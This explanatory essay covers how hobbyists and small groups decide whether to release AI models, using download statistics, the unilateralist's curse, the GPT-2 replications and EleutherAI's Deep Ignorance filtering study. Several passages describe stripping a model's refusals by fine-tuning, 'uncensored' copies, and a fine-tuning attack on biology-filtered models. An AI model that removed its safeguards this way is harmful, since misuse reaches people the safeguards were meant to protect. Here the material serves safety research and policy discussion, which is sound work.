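# How hobbyists and small independent developers decide whether to release AI models

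## Who releases AI models outside the large laboratories, and why a release cannot be undone

Small AI developers are individuals, volunteer groups, small academic teams and startups that make or modify AI models outside the largest laboratories. Many release their models, meaning they let others download them, obtain them on request or use them through a service hosted on the developer's own machines. A student with a graphics card usually decides alone whether to release a model, while the largest laboratories generally have safety teams and written policies for such decisions. Some laws also apply only to developers the size of those laboratories.

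A downloadable release consists mostly of a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its developer has also published the training data and code. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to under 40% in 2025.

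### What small developers publish

Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, so most small developers start from a base model, a model whose weights someone else has published. The model they make from it is called a derivative model.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, such as legal documents or one illustrator's drawings, and usually produces a complete new set of weights. An adapter, or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the base weights unchanged and stores a small correction to them. Suppose part of the base model is a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. The adapter stores two thin grids, B and A, of perhaps 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and the model runs with W + BA in place of W. The thin grids hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, which is why hobbyists can train adapters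 at home and share them as small files.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no further training. Quantisation makes a compressed copy of a model by storing each weight less precisely. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision and 405 gigabytes at half that precision.

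Developers put their models on a model hub, a website where people upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. Each model can have a model card, a page that describes its data, uses, tests and limits. A developer can also turn on gating, which requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download the model. Gated models, of which Meta's Llama series is the best known, drew about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

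### The size and shape of Hugging Face

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. By late October, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960, a net gain of more than 2,000 a day. A repository is one upload with its own page, so five compressed copies of the same model count as five.

Most of these uploads have almost no audience. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected 1,122,334 models that 247,838 authors had published by December 2024, an average of between four and five each. Only 8.5% of the models had received any comments or proposed changes. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total.

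A few small developers reach as many people as large companies do. Longpre and colleagues found that unaffiliated users accounted for 38.7% of downloads in 2025 and companies for 37.0%, whereas the companies' share up to 2022 was 69%. Community groups accounted for 9.6%, universities for 9.2% and non-profits for 5.4%. One individual's account, Bingsu, drew 5.3% of downloads between 2020 and 2025, compared with Google's 6.5%. These download figures are a poor guide to who uploads models. The study left out every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which excluded more than half of all models and so most of the hobbyists' work.

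Some of the busiest accounts train no models. Three accounts that specialise in repackaging other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received more than 22% of downloads of recent models. Their repackaging determines which models an ordinary computer can run.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew the family trees of 1.86 million models, using the parent that each uploader had declared. One of the smaller trees begins with a language model from IBM's Granite series. That model has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Two of the fine-tuned models have descendants of their own, and the whole family includes 146 derivatives over five generations. In other families, some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

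The study's counts show that some models have far more fine-tuned children than others, though it gives no single figure for the share of models that descend from a few bases. It found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same parent. On average, then, a fine-tuned model shares its parent with about 1,250 others. About a fifth of the fine-tuned models came from a parent that was itself fine-tuned. The true numbers are higher because many uploaders never declare a parent.

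In more recent counts, Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, put the number at 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. Much of the difference between the two Qwen totals probably comes from how derivatives are counted. In March, Hugging Face gave 113,000 for the Qwen family, and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the name.

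So the typical small developer is deciding whether to release an addition to a model that is already public, such as a new style, a language or the removal of a restriction. The developer of the base model has little say over what others make from it, or even how they license it. Across some 320,000 links between a parent model and one derived from it, Laufer and colleagues found that 15% of the derived models carried a different licence from the parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones, at times in possible breach of the parent's conditions.

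### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A developer who offers a model only through a hosted service keeps the weights and can watch what users ask for, limit the number of requests, block an account or switch the model off. These controls depend on the model running on the developer's machines. Solaiman and colleagues point out that once other people have the weights, they can keep them and run them where nobody can monitor the use. The file works without any connection to its author, and people can share it by USB stick as easily as through a hub.

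If a developer deletes a model from the hub, fewer new people will find it, and those without much technical skill may give up. But deletion does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, or the copies and derivatives that other accounts have uploaded. Longpre and colleagues' rankings of the most downloaded models include repositories named "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" and "yolo-world-mirror", whose names suggest they are copies of other developers' models.

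The developer also cannot repair a model that is already out. A software company can send its users an update, and most will install it. Choksi and colleagues observe that developers of open models rarely update them. A corrected version helps only the users who want it, since anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep the old file. Safeguards inside the weights are weak for a similar reason. A model can learn in training to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can remove the refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Gating controls only the initial download, since an approved user receives an ordinary file that they can pass on.

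Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 in early 2025. That expense protects against casual misuse of the very largest models but offers little other protection. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, which fill less than a gigabyte at two bytes each, and repackagers keep shrinking the larger models.

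Publishing a model is permanent, whereas a developer who holds one back can still publish it later. This is the main argument for staged release, in which the developer publishes smaller or restricted versions first and watches for harm before going further. While the developer waits, however, people who would have used the model go without it, and someone else may publish the same thing.

### Marginal risk

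That last possibility matters because releases are usually judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do without them. In late October 2026, one of the trending models on Hugging Face, with 1.73 million downloads shown, was a modified copy of Qwen3.8-27B labelled "uncensored", a term for models whose makers have tried to remove the refusals. A second hobbyist who publishes a similar copy adds almost nothing to what people can already do, so the marginal risk of that release is close to zero, however unpleasant the model's output. The first such copy had a higher marginal risk, and how much higher depends on what the same users could have learned from search engines, hosted services and other open models.

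The idea keeps developers from blaming a release for harms that were coming anyway, but it has a weakness when many people apply it at once. Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small steps can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. A developer who expects a rival to publish next week can count only that week's harm against their own release. If all the rivals reason this way, they may publish a model that each of them would have withheld if no one else could make it.

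### The unilateralist's curse

Even without that kind of anticipation, a harmful release becomes more likely as more people become able to make one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a simple model of it. In the model, any one of several agents can make the same step happen by acting alone. All of them care about the common good, and each acts only if they estimate that the step would do more good than harm. Each estimate equals the step's true value plus a random error, so an agent will take a harmful step if their error is large enough to make the estimate positive.

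Call the probability of that mistake p. If n agents make independent errors, the probability that none of them makes the mistake is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 developers could each release the same harmful model, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With five developers it would be 23%, and with fifty, 92%. To keep the chance down to 5% with 20 developers, each would have to be wrong no more than about once in 390 such decisions.

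In this model, the outcome depends on the single most favourable opinion in the group, which rises further above the truth with every person added. This happens even though nobody is reckless or leans towards release, and even though the group's average opinion becomes more accurate as it grows. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the step is irreversible, as it is with open weights. Among small developers, the group can also be very large, because almost anyone with a decent graphics card can make an adapter, while few groups can afford to train a big base model.

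If one of the 20 developers resolves never to release, the chance of a release falls only from 64% to 62%. The remedies therefore have to be habits that many people share. Bostrom and colleagues group them under a general "principle of conformity", that people should be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect.

Developers who know of one another can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, but often they don't know of one another, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share. A developer working alone can still correct their estimate by asking what the release would be worth if everyone else in the same position had considered it and held back. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction, because winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less. In one worked case, where both the true values and the errors follow a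 bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. According to the paper, few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

Its remaining suggestion is that agents form their own judgments but defer to others when deciding whether to act. They can follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. Where a vote is impossible, they can imagine one and go ahead only if they expect most of the others would approve. The imagined vote seems the most practical for a hobbyist because it requires no contact with anyone, though it does require an honest guess about what other people think.

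The weakest assumption in the arithmetic is that developers judge independently. Developers who read the same model cards, run the same public tests and talk on the same forums tend to make the same mistakes. If 20 developers take their views from four shared sources, they behave like four independent judges, and the 64% falls to about 19%. If they all rely on one source, it falls to 5%. Correlated errors also weaken the remedies, because a vote among people who repeat one source adds no information. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a majority that takes its opinions from a single guru, so that anyone who disagrees with him looks like a unilateralist. Another commenter objects to the assumption that developers share the same aims. A developer who wants attention or income, or who holds different values, may release a model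 without having misjudged anything.

The essay objects that the principle would block good acts along with bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War, and a vote among the officials with access to them would presumably have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the rest, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them in a useful direction. The essay replies that punishment, lost promotions and the difficulty of improving anything still hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would hold them back further.

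The objection looks right for most of the models on Hugging Face, since a mistaken release does little harm. It is less persuasive where the harm would be severe, and the formula gives one reason why caution there may prevent few beneficial releases. A beneficial release also needs only one developer's approval. If 20 cautious developers judged independently, each with a 30% chance of approving it, at least one would publish it more than 99.9% of the time.

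Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society often catches individual errors later. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it along, because years of testing follow. The unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no such checks exist, and future AI is an example of all three. Armstrong adds that smaller companies need to worry less than large ones, since regulators can more easily deal with their products after the fact. That holds for products that stay under their maker's control. If the weights are open, a regulator can order the developer to take the model down, but people who have already downloaded it will still have it.

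## The GPT-2 replications of 2019 and EleutherAI

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish its largest version. Over the next six months or so, students in two places built their own copies. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he would release his, then decided not to. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University in the United States, released theirs. All three had read the same paper and borrowed computers from the same Google programme, so their decisions are unusually easy to compare.

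### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing in bulk. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth the size of the largest. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

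OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to gain time for a discussion of when AI researchers should publish. It called the decision an experiment and cited biotechnology and computer security as fields with long experience with this problem.

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the next day that the reaction among academics who work on language had been mostly negative. Some of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that restricting access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that withholding GPT-2 would hold back research without making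 anyone safer. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

OpenAI then published larger versions in steps, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company used each interval to study the risks of one size before releasing the next. Four partner research institutions also studied the models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

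### Connor Leahy's copy

Leahy was studying at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that he spent around 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 on preparing the data and testing the code.

Those sums leave out the main expense, which was about a week of training on a cluster of TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Leahy believed the cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Google lent it to him through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that gives researchers free computing. Whenever he ran short, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without requiring formal qualifications. He mentions no conditions on publishing the result.

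On 6 June Leahy published an essay of about 11,000 words saying he would release the full model on 1 July "if, and only if," nobody showed him a convincing reason not to, and he invited readers to try. He had already published his code and a model slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 then available. He argued in the essay, among other things, that this kind of model might push people to deal better with misinformation online. On 13 June he called the release off.

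By then he also knew that his model was poor. In Leahy's *Addendum*, published the same day, he compared the two models by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N positions, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that always gave the right word a 1-in-20 chance would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. With OpenAI's help, Leahy obtained these scores:

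| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Leahy's model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 gave the right word a typical probability of about 12%, and Leahy's model gave it less than 1%. He thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released in February.

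He had missed this because his evaluation was faulty. He had let training data leak into the test data, used measures whose mathematics he did not understand, and generated his sample texts with a version saved about halfway through training. He still saw some risk in releasing the weights, because he believed he had found the faults in his set-up and that they were easy to fix. Someone could then train a stronger model from his with less computing power.

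### The argument from precedent

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost as soon as he published his plan. He talked for about an hour with OpenAI's Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. He learned that the company had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and how governments and intelligence agencies operate. Leahy was grateful but still wasn't convinced that he should hold his model back.

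Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, changed Leahy's mind with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Leahy gave his version of it in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, the post that announced his reversal. He argued that somebody will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers must already be in the habit of waiting when one of them raises a safety concern. Otherwise they will rush to publish, because publishing first helps careers and wins market share, and people who expect ridicule for a delay will not delay. He thought that releasing a copy over OpenAI's objection would weaken this habit as it was forming, so he held back, although he still stood by most of his original essay.

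Leahy's weights would have added almost nothing to what a spammer could already do. He feared the harm from what other developers would learn from his example, which an assessment of marginal risk would leave out. His approach also matches one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because he formed his own judgment and then deferred to others on whether to act.

The argument's weakness is that it gives a great deal of power to whoever raises the concern. A company with a commercial interest in withholding its model could cite safety and expect everyone else to comply. Leahy's version is more modest, since he asked researchers to accept delays for further evaluation, not permanent secrecy. The delay also had at least one checkpoint, because OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy publicly after six months.

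Some readers gave a less flattering explanation. Leahy had presented the release as important, and then the model turned out not to work. In their view, withholding it on principle let him stay relevant without giving up anything useful. They also suspected that he took the arguments seriously because admired people had treated him with respect, and that the same points from a hostile stranger would have made him more stubborn. Leahy agreed at the time that the gesture was symbolic.

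His defenders pointed out that meeting with OpenAI, the most prestigious conversation of that week, did not change his decision. He had also answered many rude critics. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the claim that he acted for status. It doesn't show how much the model's weakness affected his decision, because he learned of it in the same week that he heard Shlegeris's argument. If the copy had worked, his decision would have been a much better test of whether he would give something up for a norm.

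One critic also thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing what amounted to a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris said he would not have talked to Leahy if the plan had stayed private. Leahy was a student with no contacts, and announcing a date and asking for objections was probably the quickest way for him to find people who knew more than he did.

### The Brown University release

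Gokaslan and Cohen published their model in August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they took the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They rebuilt the training data from Reddit links with more than three upvotes, then removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia pages and documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests.

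They estimated that renting the computing power to train the model from scratch would have cost about $50,000. Google lent them the computing power, as it had to Leahy, and they added that the loan implied no endorsement of their views. They tried several times, without success, to reach the GPT-2 paper's authors with questions about the model and its evaluation. Leahy's announcement, by contrast, had led to an hour-long conversation with three OpenAI staff members.

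The two master's students who reproduced GPT-2 gave two reasons for publishing their copy. The first was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, but they had just done it with no experience in language modelling, so a very large number of other people could too. The second was that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so a public copy would help defenders.

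### How the two reasons held up

The claim about replication was right about organisations with money. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The claim was less accurate about students. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his model was several times worse. The Brown team succeeded with tested code that another group had published and a large donation of computing power.

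The argument also treats two questions as one: whether others could build the model and whether they would publish it. Before the Brown release, nobody had put a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 online. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had both held back their larger models, following OpenAI's example. For about six months, the groups able to break something like the norm Leahy hoped for kept to it, until the Brown team released its model.

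Gokaslan and Cohen's release had little practical effect, because it made a full-size model available only two or three months before OpenAI released its own in November. It probably did not force OpenAI to release the full version, since the company had written in August that it planned to do so within a few months. In November OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger models in the meantime, and said it was completing its staged release to give the field a full example of one.

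By then OpenAI also had evidence that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of machine-written text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and had seen talk of using GPT-2 for spam but no working code. They attributed much of the early talk to media coverage of the February announcement, so withholding the model to prevent misuse may have drawn some interest in misusing it.

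That search could not have found everything. In their 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues warned that state agencies and skilled criminals are hard to observe, and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions, which showed that misuse was feasible.

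The detection argument held up less well. Grover's developers had found that their largest model could recognise text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy, and they concluded that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself. OpenAI's tests suggested otherwise. Its best detector, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a smaller model that reads text but is not designed to write it, recognised the full GPT-2's output about 95% of the time. It also consistently beat detectors made by fine-tuning a GPT-2 of the same size. When OpenAI used the full GPT-2 as a detector without further training, it scored 83% to 85%, less than a simple program that counts words and word pairs.

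Defenders needed samples of the large model's writing, because detectors trained only on small models' output did badly on large models' output. But OpenAI had published hundreds of thousands of samples in May without releasing the weights. The weights were more useful for studying how an attacker might adapt the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews while the defender kept the original model as the detector, and accuracy fell to 76%. Defenders could not have measured that from a fixed set of samples, so the Brown team's argument still holds for this kind of research.

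An accuracy of 95% is too low for practical use. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 990 of them.

### What withholding GPT-2 bought

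Withholding a model that others can reproduce delays access to it, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the cost of reproduction falls. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that OpenAI originally spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, using 32 TPU chips for a week. In January 2026 Karpathy beat GPT-2's benchmark score in 3.04 hours for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. At that rate, a hobbyist with $1,000 could train a model that now costs $43,000 in a little over four years.

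By March 2026 the record was down to about two hours and $48, according to the page for Karpathy's training code, *nanochat*. These runs aim to match GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. They use newer data and methods, so they do not produce copies of the model.

OpenAI held back the full model for nine months, long enough to study detection and bring in outside researchers. It is hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm, because the feared harm did not visibly follow the release either. Jack Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison reports that Clark thought people who foresee AI risks are often right about what will happen but poor at judging when, at what scale and how severely. He warned against basing policy on such forecasts, though he still wanted governments to monitor the technology.

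### EleutherAI's case for releasing large models

Leahy favored restraint for only about a year. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was public knowledge by June 2020, and in July he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, according to EleutherAI's own history. The group began as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open.

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. A volunteer with an idea would run initial experiments, recruit others in the chat and then ask for a share of the group's donated computing. Volunteers working this way built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and then the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion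 parameters, in early 2022. Each model was the largest public one of its type in English when it came out.

EleutherAI explained its reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. One was that some safety research requires the weights of a large model. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in larger models. GPT-3 had existed for some time without catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study, and it wanted the research done before more dangerous models appeared.

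EleutherAI also argued that secrecy was futile. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 occurred when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple design works if somebody pays to make it big enough. Several companies and institutes had already built comparable models. The group expected nearly all the harm to come from the most dangerous 1% of users, who could pay for their own models. It also argued that delay would not solve the underlying problem, since cheap troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already spreading disinformation. The essay compares language models to Photoshop, which society learned to live with.

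EleutherAI's later work supports the research argument. The futility argument depends on the guess that the worst 1% cause most of the harm. If most of it comes instead from people with little money or skill, releasing the weights matters a great deal, because those people could never have trained a model themselves. GPT-4chan, a bot that one person built on an EleutherAI model, fits this second case.

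The position was also partly at odds with Leahy's earlier one. In 2019 he had tried to support a norm by withholding a model that barely worked, and EleutherAI was now publishing models that worked well. Under the precedent argument, people should take safety concerns seriously and allow time for them, and EleutherAI's members did discuss the risks at length before publishing. But the argument also requires giving weight to others' objections, and the group's essay treats OpenAI's practice of keeping models behind a paid service as largely theatre.

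### What EleutherAI did not release

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. In its essay, the group said it would not release, for example, a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times larger than GPT-3, because nobody could know what it was capable of. Leahy has since said that EleutherAI never released anything that would advance the frontier of AI, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries because the information seemed dangerous. Outsiders can't check this, because describing the withheld discoveries would reveal the information the group wanted to keep private.

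EleutherAI's models were well behind the best private ones, so the leading laboratories probably learned little from them. But EleutherAI repeatedly advanced the frontier of public models, which was the one that mattered to users without access to private models. A release can therefore add little risk of speeding up AI development but more risk of everyday misuse.

The group's openness also limited what it could control. Phang and colleagues write that members considered major releases carefully but could not examine every conversation on a public server in the same way, so they relied on community norms for those conversations. One sympathetic observer of EleutherAI pointed out that once volunteers have given months of free time to building a public model, it is very hard to tell them that it should stay private. A group is therefore better off deciding before it recruits them, even though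 that is when it knows least about what it will build.

EleutherAI did delay releases for other reasons. It had planned to release GPT-NeoX-20B at the end of 2021. According to its history of that period, the model was still improving when it reached the end of the training data, so the team started a second pass to see what would happen.

Leahy later ran Conjecture, a startup that by default does not publish its models. Critics of the company have suggested that he favoured openness while it brought him support, and secrecy once he worked among more cautious people. That is possible, but models had also become much more capable by then, which would be a good reason to reconsider.

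### Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and now has 15 staff. As other groups began to publish large models, it shifted its focus to studying them. One of its projects addresses the problem that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, so the dangerous knowledge remains in the model.

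O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model could avoid learning the knowledge in the first place. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, chose biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training set passed at this point.
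2. A small language model, which the team had trained on examples of worrying and harmless text, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it scores as too risky.

The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing that training required. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the main training set. For another, they used the second stage only for the final phase of training, which concentrates on higher-quality and specialised text.

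The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack, lasting more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards.

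A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of their defences, alone or together, stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then also supplied the information. The models were also weak for their size, because the team had stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public version of the biology test. The filtering results may not carry over to larger models, which might infer missing facts from the rest of their training data.

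The method is also of little direct use to most small developers. The filtering has to happen before the main training, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes somebody else's base model inherits whatever that model has already learned. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, which would cost almost $9,000 at the $3 per processor-hour that Karpathy quotes. That is a minor expense for an organisation that trains base models but a lot for an individual.

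EleutherAI published the filtering code, the data and the models, including the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model added little risk because stronger public models of the same size already existed, and researchers need it as a comparison. The group had promised this kind of research in its original essay, although the work required money to train new models as well as access to existing ones.

### How typical EleutherAI is

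Few developers of open models work like this. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included volunteer groups, research institutes, startups and large technology companies, and most had some formal organisation. The developers' reasons for working in the open included widening access to AI, supporting open science, building up a regional industry and serving languages that the big models cover poorly.

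According to Linåker and colleagues, most open language models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, in which a team works largely on its own and outsiders join only after publication. EleutherAI is one of a few exceptions. Another is BigScience, which brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries to build the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI was unusually open even among these. Phang and colleagues note that BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat and that LAION, another volunteer group, kept a second, private server for much of its research.

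All 14 projects covered by the interviews made language models that they meant to share, so the study can't show how often teams build a model and decide against releasing it. It also doesn't represent the individuals who upload most of the models on Hugging Face, few of whom could train a large language model from scratch.

Leahy announced his release plan more than three weeks before the date he had set, and a stranger talked him out of it. More often, a team develops a model first and tells people afterwards. Outsiders then usually learn about the model on the day they can download it, too late for an objection to stop the release.

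## A face-swapping project and the limits of open-source licences

Developers can still try to discourage misuse after publishing their work. A 2022 interview study shows how one volunteer group tried. The group makes a program for creating deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. It publishes source code, while most hobbyists on Hugging Face publish weights, but in both cases anyone can copy the files, change them and run them unobserved.

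### The study

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied a face-swapping project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics in public. An anonymous Reddit user had posted the first widely available face-swapping algorithm, and the project's founder copied it to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Later leaders rewrote the program and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The project takes donations but has no company behind it, and its chat server often had more than 500 people online at once.

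David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the leaders for permission and drafted a recruitment message with them, which one leader posted on the server. Eleven people completed interviews, most about an hour long. They included developers, moderators, hobbyist users and people who made deepfakes for a living. All were men, most were from the United States and Europe, and their median time with the project was two years.

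Eleven interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is. Even a random sample of that size would miss a view held by one member in ten about 31% of the time, and this sample wasn't random. The interviewees volunteered after a message from their leaders, and anyone using the program for abusive pornography had little reason to come forward. The researchers also picked a project that had taken a public stand, so developers of similar tools may well care less.

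### Why the developers did not restrict the program

Free software rests on Freedom 0, the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Several members thought it settled the matter. The Free Software Foundation, which promotes the principle, applies it even to torture. Widder summarises its reasons in a 2022 essay for Stack Overflow, *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* The foundation thinks a ban on torture would be unenforceable, and expects that if authors each banned what they opposed, from war to meat production, nobody could comply with all the terms. The second reason is persuasive for software that combines code from many authors. But Freedom 0 only limits what developers may forbid. They could still make some uses harder by adding a filter or leaving out a feature, as long as users remained free to change the code.

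Members also believed that they could not abandon the GPL. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said. By then this was largely true, because anyone who distributes a modified version of GPL code must keep the same terms, and replacing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. A moderator added that giving up open source would "kill the project" by driving away volunteers. The leader who regretted having so little control had helped to choose the licence. His regret is a good reason for a new project to think about misuse before it accepts other people's code.

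The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify deepfakes. Many members saw no point, because anyone could remove either one from the code. In a podcast from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, Widder replied that a filter works like a speed bump, because many people who want to make pornography cannot program, and that preventing even 10% of the harm would spare real victims. One interviewee likewise said a restriction would stop many people, though not highly skilled programmers.

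But once one good programmer publishes a copy without the filter, nobody else needs the skill to remove it. AI models that write code have also made the filter easier to remove since 2022. A filter would therefore help mainly if the unfiltered copies were hard to find or badly maintained, which depends partly on whether sites such as GitHub host them.

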